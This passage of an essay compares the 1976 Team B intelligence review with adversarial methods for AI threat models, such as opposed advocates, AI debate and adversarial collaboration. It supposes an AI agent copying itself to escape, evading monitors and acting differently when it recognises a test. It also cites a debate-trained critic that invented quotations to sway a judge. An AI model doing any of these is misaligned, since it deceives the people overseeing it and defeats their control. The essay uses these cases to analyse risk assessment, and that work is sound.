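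According to the panel's report, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, the members had to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates suggested. Nobody set up a fourth panel to examine the case that Soviet objectives were less ambitious and less threatening than the estimates suggested.

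According to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the panel's members agreed on 18 August to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The panel's library of documents wasn't due until the following Monday. Some members already knew earlier estimates from their government jobs, so the timing doesn't prove that they ignored the evidence. But people who agree on their brief before the files arrive are unlikely to report that the other side was right.

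The two teams wrote their drafts with little contact and exchanged them in late October. They then confronted each other formally three times. Pipes describes a crowded meeting at CIA headquarters on 5 November, where the head of Team A let his junior staff speak first. One of them had barely begun to criticise Team B's draft when a Team B member asked him a question that left him open-mouthed and unable to answer.

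The exercise was supposed to be secret. The *Boston Globe* reported on it on 20 October, before the teams had met, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page on 26 December. The Senate committee could not establish who had talked to reporters. Members of the Pipes panel had discussed how to get their report published, including by writing articles that left out the classified material, but that isn't evidence that any of them leaked it. One member, Paul Wolfowitz, worried that selective leaks would distort and discredit the report.

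Participants disagreed about how the exercise affected the estimate. Pipes thought the estimate that Team A presented in December matched his panel's position on all essential points. Howard Stoertz, who had led Team A, replied in a letter to the magazine that the estimators had accepted some valid points but had not simply adopted the panels' views. He said their concern had been growing for years because Soviet programmes kept expanding. The Senate committee also rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had turned the estimate "180 degrees".

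### Give-and-take on missiles, stalemate on motives

The Senate committee found the technical panels the most rewarding part of the exercise. On those panels, the two sides listened to each other and the outsiders contributed constructively. The two sides on the Soviet objectives panel had little give-and-take about the broader issues, and the committee concluded that the organisers' choice of members had "predetermined" that panel's outcome.

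The committee blamed both sides. The agencies had sent relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents, and the officials in charge had supervised the objectives panel loosely. The panel had spent much of its time criticising old estimates, although the agreed task was to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Team A's discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful, which made it easy for the panel to criticise.

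We can't tell from the exercise whether this method suits technical questions but not questions about motives, because the panel with the vaguest question also had the most one-sided membership. A mixed panel might have argued productively about Soviet objectives, and the missile panel's argument might have been useless if all its members had publicly called Soviet missiles superb.

Pipes objected to the inquiry itself. Its staff had assigned the drafting to a recently retired CIA employee, and an early version accused Pipes's panel of conspiring with the advisory board. The committee removed the personal attacks after Pipes and two colleagues sent rebuttals. His complaint is a reason to treat the verdict on his panel with caution, but the report also criticised the agencies for sending junior staff into the debate, which would be unlikely if it had been written to protect the CIA.

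Gary Hart, one of three senators who added their own views, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies could already dissent from an estimate, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA did. He saw some value in worst-case analysis if readers know what it is and can discount it, but he did not think a national estimate should rely mainly on it.

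Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it was reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the estimators, since the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. He compared the panel to an imaginary one from 1962 whose members had doubted the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will accuse any panel of bias.

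This argument for choosing members by their known opinions is a good one when the organiser knows which way the old estimate is wrong. The advisory board thought it knew, because the forecasts of the 1960s had been too low. But Garthoff reports that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces, so the agencies were already erring in the other direction on this question when the panel met. At a joint meeting of the panels in September 1976, someone whose name the censors removed suggested that the errors ran in cycles, with periods of underestimation following periods of overestimation.

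An organiser who isn't sure whether an estimate is too high or too low could appoint two outside panels with opposite leanings and give both the same files. It would be informative if the panel that expected a greater threat concluded that the estimate was too high, or if the other panel concluded that it was too low. If a panel reaches the conclusion it started with, the organiser learns little beyond its arguments and evidence.

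Malcolm Wallop attacked the inquiry for refusing to say whose estimates were correct. He wrote that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so the committee couldn't judge quality by looking only at procedure. He was right that a fair procedure can produce a wrong answer. But in 1978 nobody in Washington could check the estimates against Soviet files, and Wallop's confidence rested on how he interpreted the Soviet build-up. A company deciding whether to release an AI system must likewise judge the challenge before it learns what the system will do.

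### Good criticism, weak alternative

*The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (CIA, 1977), a February draft assessment by the agencies' own staff, compared the panel's criticisms with the estimates written since 1960. The staff had hoped that critics with the same data would build a well-documented alternative, but found the panel's version "asserted, not documented". They also called the panel's account of the intelligence record disturbing and agreed with much of it.

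The panel's most important charge was that the agencies were mirror-imaging, which means assuming that others share your goals and values. American leaders thought a nuclear war would destroy both sides, so they wanted enough weapons to retaliate after any attack and saw little use in having more. According to the panel, the agencies assumed that Soviet leaders thought the same way.

The reviewers upheld this charge. In the 1960s the estimators had expected the Soviet Union to be satisfied with roughly as many missiles as the United States had. Documents available at the time showed that Soviet planners had tentatively considered the American doctrine under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s, but the analysts had not studied them closely enough. The reviewers rejected the panel's examples of anti-submarine warfare and beam weapons, because they found that the estimators had discussed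 the differences between the two countries and reached a different conclusion from the panel.

They also worked through four other criticisms:

- The panel said the agencies neglected "soft" evidence, such as Soviet military writings, in favour of "hard" evidence, such as satellite photographs. The reviewers found that attention to soft evidence had dropped in the late 1960s and was recovering, slowly, because the agencies had lost many of the people who could analyse it.
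- The panel said the agencies assessed each weapons programme separately and missed the overall pattern. The reviewers largely agreed, adding that officials had shown little interest in a broader analysis.
- The panel said the estimates contained unsupported judgements about the balance between US and Soviet forces. In several recent estimates, the reviewers found reasonable support for about half of these judgements.
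- The panel suspected that estimators had played down the Soviet build-up because of its implications for arms-control talks. The reviewers rejected this. They put the low forecasts down to ordinary analytical mistakes, such as relying too much on the missile programmes then under way.

The reviewers belonged to the community they were judging, so their admissions are more convincing than their defence of their colleagues' motives. Their verdict also differs sharply from that of Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and arms negotiator, who writes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong. Separating Team B's criticism of the agencies' methods from its claims about Soviet forces resolves much of the disagreement. Team B could be right that the estimators had misunderstood Soviet thinking and still be wrong about what the Soviet Union would build.

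### Did the better panel get closer to the truth?

Missile accuracy is the best test, because the technical panel worked well and Soviet figures are now available. Analysts measure accuracy by "circular error probable", the radius of the circle around the target in which half the warheads land. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compares the US estimates with papers kept by a Soviet official who had advised on the defence industry.

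| Soviet missiles | US estimate before Team B | Later US estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missiles with several separately aimed warheads, in service from 1974 | 470 m | 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, first tested in 1977 | 280 m (forecast for the next generation) | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The first group's estimate became less accurate. It was off by about 180 to 230 metres before the exercise and by 250 to 300 metres afterwards.

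Differences of this size matter because the agencies wanted to know whether Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. If misses scatter around the target in a bell curve, the chance that a warhead lands within a distance r is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²), where CEP is the circular error probable. If a warhead must land within 300 metres to destroy a silo, a round figure assumed here, the chance is about 12% for a missile with a CEP of 700 metres, 25% at 470 metres and 32% at 400 metres. At 250 metres, the middle of the later US estimate for the improved missiles, it is 63%.

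Podvig writes that the change from 470 to 400 metres had little effect by itself but major consequences when combined with other developments. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing the improved missiles, and US analysts apparently mistook them for a more advanced generation they had expected in the 1980s. By 1978 the agencies thought most American land-based missiles would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981, which politicians called the "window of vulnerability". In 1981 US intelligence described a Soviet capability that, by Podvig's calculations, the Soviet force barely reached in 1991.

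It is less certain how much of this error came from Team B. Podvig reports that the agencies at first contested the panel's conclusions, then generally assumed higher missile accuracy in the estimates after 1976. Garthoff attributes the overestimates of the late 1970s to the new missile tests and says that Team B's "unproven assertions" had no influence on them. Both may be right, since the tests Garthoff cites involved the improved missiles, while the change from 470 to 400 metres applied to the earlier ones.

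The minutes suggest why a well-run panel could push the estimate in the wrong direction. Roland Herbst, who spoke for the accuracy panel at the September meeting, said that accuracy depends on the quality of the guidance system and that no data existed on the guidance systems of the SS-18 and SS-19, two of the most important new missiles. His group nonetheless believed that Soviet instruments were better than the official estimate assumed, that the designers had intended the missiles to be very accurate, and that the Soviet Union was working hard to improve them. More discussion with Team A could have exposed this gap in the evidence but not filled it.

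The panel on air defence is harder to check. At the September meeting, Jim Drake said that Soviet defences could probably stop all but 10 or 15% of the American bomber force, an estimate no war ever tested. He and Charles Lerch, who also spoke about air defence, complained of having more data than they could evaluate in the time available, the opposite of Herbst's problem. An organiser who gives two teams the same evidence therefore needs to check that it contains what they need and that they have time to read it.

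### What the objectives panel predicted

The Pipes panel also made claims about weapons, and Garthoff checked several of them. The panel forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. The panel also considerably overestimated the bomber's range, which mattered because the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about whether the Backfire could attack American territory. General John Vogt, a panel member, told the others that it was clearly a strategic weapon. The CIA had consistently argued that the bomber was meant for targets around the edges of Europe and Asia, and the Soviet air force trained with it and deployed it for those missions.

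The panel expected a mobile defence system against ballistic missiles, which the Soviet Union never fielded. It criticised the official prediction that the mobile SS-16 missile programme would stay small, but the Soviet Union deployed no SS-16s. It also saw no sign that the needs of the civilian economy were holding back Soviet strategic forces. In 1982, however, CIA analysts concluded that Soviet defence spending had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. The official estimates had been similarly mistaken, putting growth at 4 to 5%.

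US intelligence had found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without sound. According to Garthoff, the panel regarded this as ominous rather than reassuring. An absence of evidence can be worrying if the other side is good at hiding things, but then the analyst should say what evidence would be reassuring, because a search can't test the threat estimate if finding a programme and failing to find one both raise it.

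The panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Podvig found little support for this in the documents. The Soviet programme concentrated on missiles and command systems that could survive an attack and retaliate. Engineers strengthened silos, developed mobile missiles and built early-warning radars, but the government did not deploy a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate. It would probably have wanted one if it had been preparing to strike first.

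Podvig attributes the size of the Soviet build-up mainly to inertia in the defence industry. Soviet planners wanted 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on intercontinental missiles by the early 1980s and intended to stay at that level, but US intelligence predicted in the early 1980s that they would have about 10,000 by 1988. Inertia is easy to miss as an explanation in a contest between one team that sees a strategy of deterrence and another that sees a strategy of conquest.

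Garthoff agrees that no evidence shows Soviet leaders believed they could achieve a war-winning superiority, though he accepts that nobody can settle the question completely. Even so, the panel was right that Soviet military doctrine differed from the American doctrine of mutual destruction. The CIA reviewers, who had no reason to flatter the panel, confirmed this. The panel went wrong when it inferred from this difference a detailed account of what the Soviets wanted instead.

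Pipes defended his conclusions in 1986 by pointing to people who had come to share them. He wrote that studies under President Carter had found that the Soviet Union was developing the ability to strike first, and that the Reagan administration had built its defence policy on similar views. This agreement shows that the panel's ideas were influential, but it isn't independent evidence that they were true, because the officials were working from US intelligence that overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

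In its recent introduction to the panel's report, the National Institute for Public Policy defends Team B on different grounds. It credits the team with exposing mirror-imaging and the habit of looking at each weapons programme in isolation, and argues that US analysts still make these mistakes. This defence is stronger, since the CIA reviewers accepted both criticisms in 1977, but it doesn't justify the forecast of 500 bombers.

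On many of these questions the official estimates were also too alarming, though less so than Team B's. Garthoff says that the agencies had needed "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'". A policymaker who averaged the two estimates, 470 and 400 metres, would have got 435, still far from the true figure of 650 to 700. Two teams can argue vigorously and leave everyone with the impression that the answer must lie between them. Before drafting starts, an organiser could ask both teams what would make the risk much lower than either expects, and what would make it much higher.

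### Separating what an AI can do from what it wants

Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, accepted that outsiders might usefully evaluate Soviet capabilities. But the Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes him as saying it should have been obvious that an "independent" analysis of Soviet objectives was impractical. That goes too far, because Podvig learned a good deal about Soviet objectives from what the government chose to build and what it gave up. The panel could have tried something similar in 1976 by writing down which programmes it would expect from a country preparing to strike first and which from one preparing to retaliate.

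AI developers face both kinds of question. In the invented chain, step two is the probability that an agent with access tries to copy itself, which depends largely on its motives, or whatever serves as motives in an AI system. Step three is the probability that the company's monitoring fails to stop the attempt, which depends largely on the capabilities of the agent and the monitor. A company could give the steps to different pairs of teams, with people who study the behaviour of AI models working on step two and engineers running drills for step three.

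For the capability question, the two teams should agree on a test wherever they can. If one says the monitor would miss 20% of careful attempts and the other says 60%, they can design a drill together and count the misses. Where no test exists, they should say so, as Herbst did about the missile guidance systems, and give a wide range instead of a confident correction.

Motives are harder to measure, but the developer can put its agent through the same crisis a thousand times with small changes, which the CIA could not do with the Soviet leadership. The teams could predict how often the agent will try to copy itself when its instructions forbid it, when a second copy would make its task easier, or when it has reason to think nobody is watching. The results would still need interpretation, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

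Analysts of AI agents can also fall into mirror-imaging, for example by assuming that an agent would never copy itself because a loyal employee wouldn't, or that it must want to survive because people do. Like the Soviet military journals, what the agent writes about its own reasons is evidence that it would be foolish to ignore or to treat as a full explanation of its behaviour. A team that rejects a human analogy still needs evidence for whatever it proposes instead.

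The two questions can't be kept completely apart. Pipes gave the example of someone buying a knife, which means one thing if the buyer is a chef and another if he leads a street gang. Similarly, an agent that copies a file may be making a backup or trying to escape. The technical team should therefore record what happened and how often before the other team proposes a motive.

The same suspicion can enter an estimate twice. In 1976 the accuracy panel lacked data on guidance systems, so it relied on what it believed the Soviet designers were trying to achieve, while other analysts used the missiles' supposed accuracy as evidence of hostile intentions. Suppose an AI company's Team B suspects that an agent is hiding its abilities. It raises the probability of step two from 0.4 to 0.8 because such an agent probably wants to escape, and of step three from 0.2 to 0.4 because the agent would probably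 evade the monitor. The probability of the whole chain rises from 2% to 8%, though the team has no new evidence for either step.

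## Opposed advocates before a judge

The 1976 exercise had no judge. Team A argued with its critics and then wrote the official estimate itself. An organisation could instead handle a disputed step in a threat model as a court would, with two advocates arguing opposite sides and a judge deciding between them. Both advocates would get the same records and a single claim to argue over, such as "our monitoring stops at least 80% of careful attempts to copy the model". Each would make a case and answer the other's. The judge might be a minister or the executive who approves releases, and would usually know less about the subject than either advocate.

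The economic argument for using opposed advocates is that they may look harder for evidence than a neutral analyst would. But each advocate would like to leave out whatever helps the other, while a neutral analyst could look for evidence in both directions and report all of it.

### Why a neutral analyst may stop looking

The best-known version of this argument is in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999). *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model. A decision-maker can keep the status quo or move away from it in either of two opposite directions. If she receives evidence for only one direction, she moves that way. If she receives evidence for both or neither, she keeps the status quo. She can't prove in a contract dispute how hard anyone searched for evidence or what they found, so any bonus has to depend on her final decision.

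In the invented case of the AI agent that copies itself, the status quo is the company's draft estimate of 2%. One search is for evidence that the risk is higher, such as the results of a drill with careful escape attempts. The other is for evidence that it is lower, such as a limit on outgoing transfers. Suppose each search finds evidence with probability x, independently of the other.

The company hires one analyst and pays her a bonus only if the estimate changes. With one search, her chance of the bonus is x. With two, she gets it only if exactly one of them succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). At x = 0.5, both figures are 0.5, so the second search takes weeks of work without improving her chance. At x = 0.6, the second search lowers her chance from 0.6 to 0.48.

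Suppose the company instead hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only if the estimate moves her way. If both search, each is paid when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which has probability x(1 − x), or 0.25 at x = 0.5. An advocate who doesn't search has no chance of being paid. A bonus of four times the cost of a search is therefore enough to make searching worthwhile.

When x is below 0.5, a large enough bonus can get the single analyst to do both searches, but it is expensive. If x is 0.3 and each search takes $10,000 of effort, the second search raises her chance of the bonus from 0.30 to 0.42, so the bonus has to be at least $10,000 / 0.12, or about $83,000. The company would pay $35,000 on average for $20,000 of work. With two advocates, each needs a bonus of $10,000 / 0.21, or about $48,000, and the pair costs $20,000 on average.

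Some laboratory evidence supports the basic claim. In the *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011) experiment, people chose to make both of two conflicting efforts significantly less often when one person had both tasks than when two people had one each.

A milder version of this incentive is common, though few companies pay analysts this way and many analysts care about being right. Suppose an analyst spends two months on step three of the chain, the chance that monitoring fails to stop the agent. She finds that careful attempts triple the failure rate and that the transfer limit cuts it to a quarter. If the two effects multiply, the estimate goes from 2% to 1.5%, so her manager sees little change even though she has learned a great deal.

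A manager who gives a single investigator credit for both findings removes much of the reason to hire advocates, though perhaps not all of it. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that pay for information as well as for decisions, and concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

Timing also affects the incentives. If the advocate for a higher estimate finds her evidence in the first week, the best her opponent can do is bring the estimate back to 2%, which earns him nothing, so he stops working. The company could pay both advocates when the estimate stays at 2%, but then they can collect money for doing nothing. Beniers and colleagues suggest having them take turns, with the second advocate's reward depending on what the first one found. They compare this to government budgets, where the spending ministries make their case first and the finance ministry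 then looks for cuts. A company could let the challenger go first and then pay the defender for a successful answer. Taking turns would make the process slower or leave less time for searching.

### Silence as evidence

In those models nobody can hide or forge evidence. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examined competition between parties who provide verifiable information to influence a decision. It found that a strategically sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need competition.

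Suppose a judge knows that the company ran a drill, but not how it went. If the company says nothing, she assumes the worst, so a company whose monitor caught 90% of the attempts will publish the result. She will then take silence as a sign of 80% or less, so a company at 80% will publish too, and so on down the scale. This reasoning fails if she doesn't know that there was a drill.

A judge without that knowledge or sophistication generally can't rely on competition alone to make up for the lack. Milgrom and Roberts make an exception when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because competition can then reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for either. A challenger who gains from a bad drill result will disclose it if they have seen it. Two developers arguing about whose model is safer are not opposed enough, because neither gains by mentioning a danger that both models share.

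Even an expert judge may do better with advocates. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, a theoretical comparison, finds that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two opposing parties. This is because extra information becomes more valuable the more an interested party already has, which isn't true of the arbitrator's own information.

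Applying these results to AI threat models depends on three assumptions, which an organiser can check in advance. The judge has to be able to verify the evidence. The two sides need comparable ability and access, which the junior analysts who faced Team B in 1976 did not have. The judge also has to be suitably sceptical, which includes asking what tests the company ran and didn't mention.

### Debates before people who know less

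AI researchers have tested a version of this arrangement as a way to supervise systems that outperform people. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a person who knows less than they do. Most experiments since then compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the earlier results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two studies in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In that set-up, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that training or selecting the debaters to be more persuasive improved the results.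 When Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed the hidden text, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Part of the benefit in the hidden-text studies may therefore come from the debaters supplying facts, with little improvement in the judge's ability to weigh them. That would still help a minister who will never read a company's monitoring logs.

Two later studies used factual claims on which the judges already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, answering before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. The adviser had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Carro and colleagues used less familiar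 subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules), and gave each person only one debate or one session with an adviser.

| Claims | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar technologies | Two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar technologies | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

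The debaters helped in both studies and the single adviser didn't. The gain in the second study looks larger than it is, though. Its debate group started well below 50%, so replacing their first answers with coin tosses would have produced more than half of the improvement. The two groups also started ten points apart, which makes their gains hard to compare.

In the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage over a single adviser came mostly from judges with mainstream views. Their final accuracy was 71.1% after a debate and about 56% after hearing one adviser. Sceptics reached 69.0% after a debate and 64.3% with an adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters for AI risk because the organiser would most like to know whether debate works on a judge who starts with the wrong view.

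Both studies compared two opposed partisans with a single partisan, who had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Neither tested the comparison that the economists make, so these experiments can't rule out that a neutral analyst who reports everything she finds would do better than either arrangement.

The judges' confidence also matters, because a threat model needs probabilities. Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges did clearly better after a debate, scoring 0.231, than after hearing one adviser, when they scored 0.335. But the debate score is only slightly better than always saying 50%, and the adviser score is worse. Both groups were overconfident, especially when more than 80% sure.

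Carro and colleagues found that more confident judges were still more accurate. Among people who had watched a debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When small groups of judges voted without discussion and each vote was weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In other groups, discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. An organiser with three judges should therefore probably collect their verdicts separately. Averaging separate estimates also worked well for the intelligence analysts tested by Mandel and colleagues.

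### AI judges and dishonest critics

The evidence is weaker for using a language model as the judge, which a company may want to do if it runs hundreds of these debates. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already, so debate could add little. All of these judges are also well behind the best current models.

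*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more useful account of when an AI judge benefits from debate. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than the usual consultancy, because no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

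Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and had no detectable effect in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge summarised its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before any human hearing it would be sensible to check whether the challenger knows more than the judge about the step being challenged, and whether the judge will look anything up.

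Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later rounds made no measurable difference. One independent written critique may therefore help nearly as much as a full debate, with much less effort.

That saving is risky if the critic gains by winning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments that trained AI models through debate, using a judge's verdict as the reward. One critic learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that its opponent had misread the question, which easily swayed the judge. The experimenters also weakened a judge by switching off its written reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. Additional rounds of debate, including a reply from the first speaker, helped this judge more than they helped a stronger one. So a reply may be unnecessary when the critic is honest but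 valuable when the critic wants to win. The advocates in the economic model want to win because they are paid for winning.

### When the better speaker wins

Debate finds the truth only if the true side tends to be more convincing. Its inventors assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Without an opponent to refute it, a false argument can often persuade. In 140 sessions of the COVID-19 study, a judge who had started with the right answer faced an adviser arguing for the wrong one, and about half of those judges changed their minds.

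In the study by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven copies of the same AI model also gave discouraging results. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, where minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to the right one 27.8% of the time.

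Some advocates are also much more persuasive than others. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that conversational AI can out-persuade skilled persuaders who have strong incentives to succeed. Persuading people isn't the same as misleading them, so this result doesn't show that a judge who hears both sides would reach more wrong verdicts.

A hearing is unbalanced if only one side has a strong AI system. The debate experiments avoided this by using the same model for both debaters, so neither was a better speaker. But if a developer writes its defence with its best unreleased model, and the challenger is an analyst at a small charity with an ordinary subscription, the developer could win for reasons that have nothing to do with its monitoring. An organiser can reduce the imbalance by giving both sides the same model and budget.

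An organiser can also test the judges by repeating the hearing with the advocates on opposite sides and a different judge from the same pool. If the claim wins both times, the evidence may be deciding the outcome, but if the same advocate wins both times, the judges are probably rewarding skill. One swap is weak evidence because two judges can disagree for many reasons, but a company that holds dozens of hearings could work out how often the same advocate wins after swapping sides.

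A simpler protection is to require advocates to cite a specific log, test result or document for every factual claim, and to have a clerk check each source before the judge rules. The clerk would quickly catch an invented quotation. Misleading selection is harder to catch, because every document an advocate cites can be genuine. The opposing advocate has to find what was left out, which requires access to the same files.

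### Which steps to argue before a judge

All of these experiments used questions with a known right answer. Parts of a threat model resemble these questions. For example, records can show whether a filter was on during a particular month, or whether the agent can reach the file containing the model. A judge can rule on such claims, but a hearing is unnecessary when one person can check the answer in an afternoon.

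Advocates are most useful where checkable evidence exists but is too scattered or too long for the judge to read. For step four of the invented chain, the company assumed it would know about an escaped copy two times out of three. The relevant evidence might sit in three years of drill reports, thousands of alerts and the weekend staff rota. One advocate would look for alerts that somebody read in time and the other for alerts that nobody opened, whereas a neutral analyst might stop after finding a few of each.

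The advocates can also argue about what a test result means. If the monitor caught 80% of attempts in a drill, they can accept that figure and debate whether the attempts resembled what a capable agent would do, by comparing the drill's methods with the agent's behaviour in other tests. When they disagree about something a new drill could measure, the judge should order the drill and postpone the ruling.

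The format is poorly suited to step two, the chance that an agent with access tries to copy itself. Both advocates can quote transcripts of the agent's behaviour, but an agent that obeys its instructions in a transcript may be obedient or may have recognised the test. The judge would have to choose the more plausible explanation, and a persuasive speaker has the greatest advantage when the judge must decide that way. A hearing may still expose a bad argument on either side, but the probability shouldn't come from the verdict.

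A judge can reasonably decide whether a proposed pathway, such as the employee who steals the file, belongs in the threat model, but she can't confirm that the list of pathways is complete. If she rejects five proposed pathways, she learns that those five were unconvincing, but the challenger may have lacked the imagination to find better ones.

It would be better to ask the judge to rule on each disputed fact than on the total probability. If one advocate defends a total of 2% and the other 8%, a tired executive may settle on 5% without deciding anything about the monitoring, the network or the staff. The judge should also give her probability for the step each fact affects, before and after the hearing. If the company can't show her the evidence for a step, even in confidence, she should leave that step undecided, because she could only decide it by trusting one of the advocates.

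## Joint work between people who disagree about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree must say at the start what would change their minds, which an advocate before a judge has no reason to do. They agree on the question, design a test that both sides accept, and write down what each possible result would mean before anyone sees the data. Unlike role-players, they believe what they argue, and they can't win by being eloquent because the answer comes from the test.

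### A dispute about a bank teller

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped to popularise the method, used it to argue about one of his own best-known findings. He and Amos Tversky had described a politically active woman called Linda, and many people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig believed the error would disappear if researchers asked how many women out of 100 like Linda fitted each description. He also suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, so he proposed replacing "and" with "and are" or "who are".

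*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes how Hertwig and Kahneman settled on joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They made the same prediction for the wording "who are" and different predictions for "and are", so only "and are" could separate their views. Asking for numbers out of 100 was not enough to remove the conjunction error, but the error disappeared with Hertwig's wordings when the researchers dropped some filler items from the list of descriptions. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the findings differently. A later replication with 1,032 people, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, also had mixed results.

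The 2001 paper presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) credits Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke with an earlier, similar collaboration.

A company could use the procedure on step three of the invented chain, where an engineer expects the monitor to miss 20% of careful copying attempts and a critic expects 60%. They agree on a drill of 50 attempts, written by someone who works for neither. The engineer commits to an estimate of at least 0.5 if the monitor misses 30 or more, and the critic commits to at most 0.25 if it misses 10 or fewer. They also need to decide what 20 misses would mean, because otherwise each could claim that the result supported their view.

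Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration seldom give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of such scientists, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One respondent said the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. That kind of finding is useful for a threat model because a monitor may well catch one kind of attempt and miss another.

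The need for both sides to agree on a test can also weaken it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of the dispute. For example, a sceptic and a worried researcher could easily agree to test whether an agent can copy a file when told to, but their disagreement may be about whether it would do so against instructions.

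### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute brought the two sides of the AI debate together in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the tournament's four stages to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

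Rewarding people for improving others' forecasts is a better incentive than paying an advocate to win, because a persuasive but misleading argument makes those forecasts worse. This approach works best on questions that resolve soon, since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades.

The experts and superforecasters in the tournament didn't persuade each other much about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Critics blamed the tournament's design. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before the tournament, and Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise.

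### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, partly to test those explanations. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes its eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

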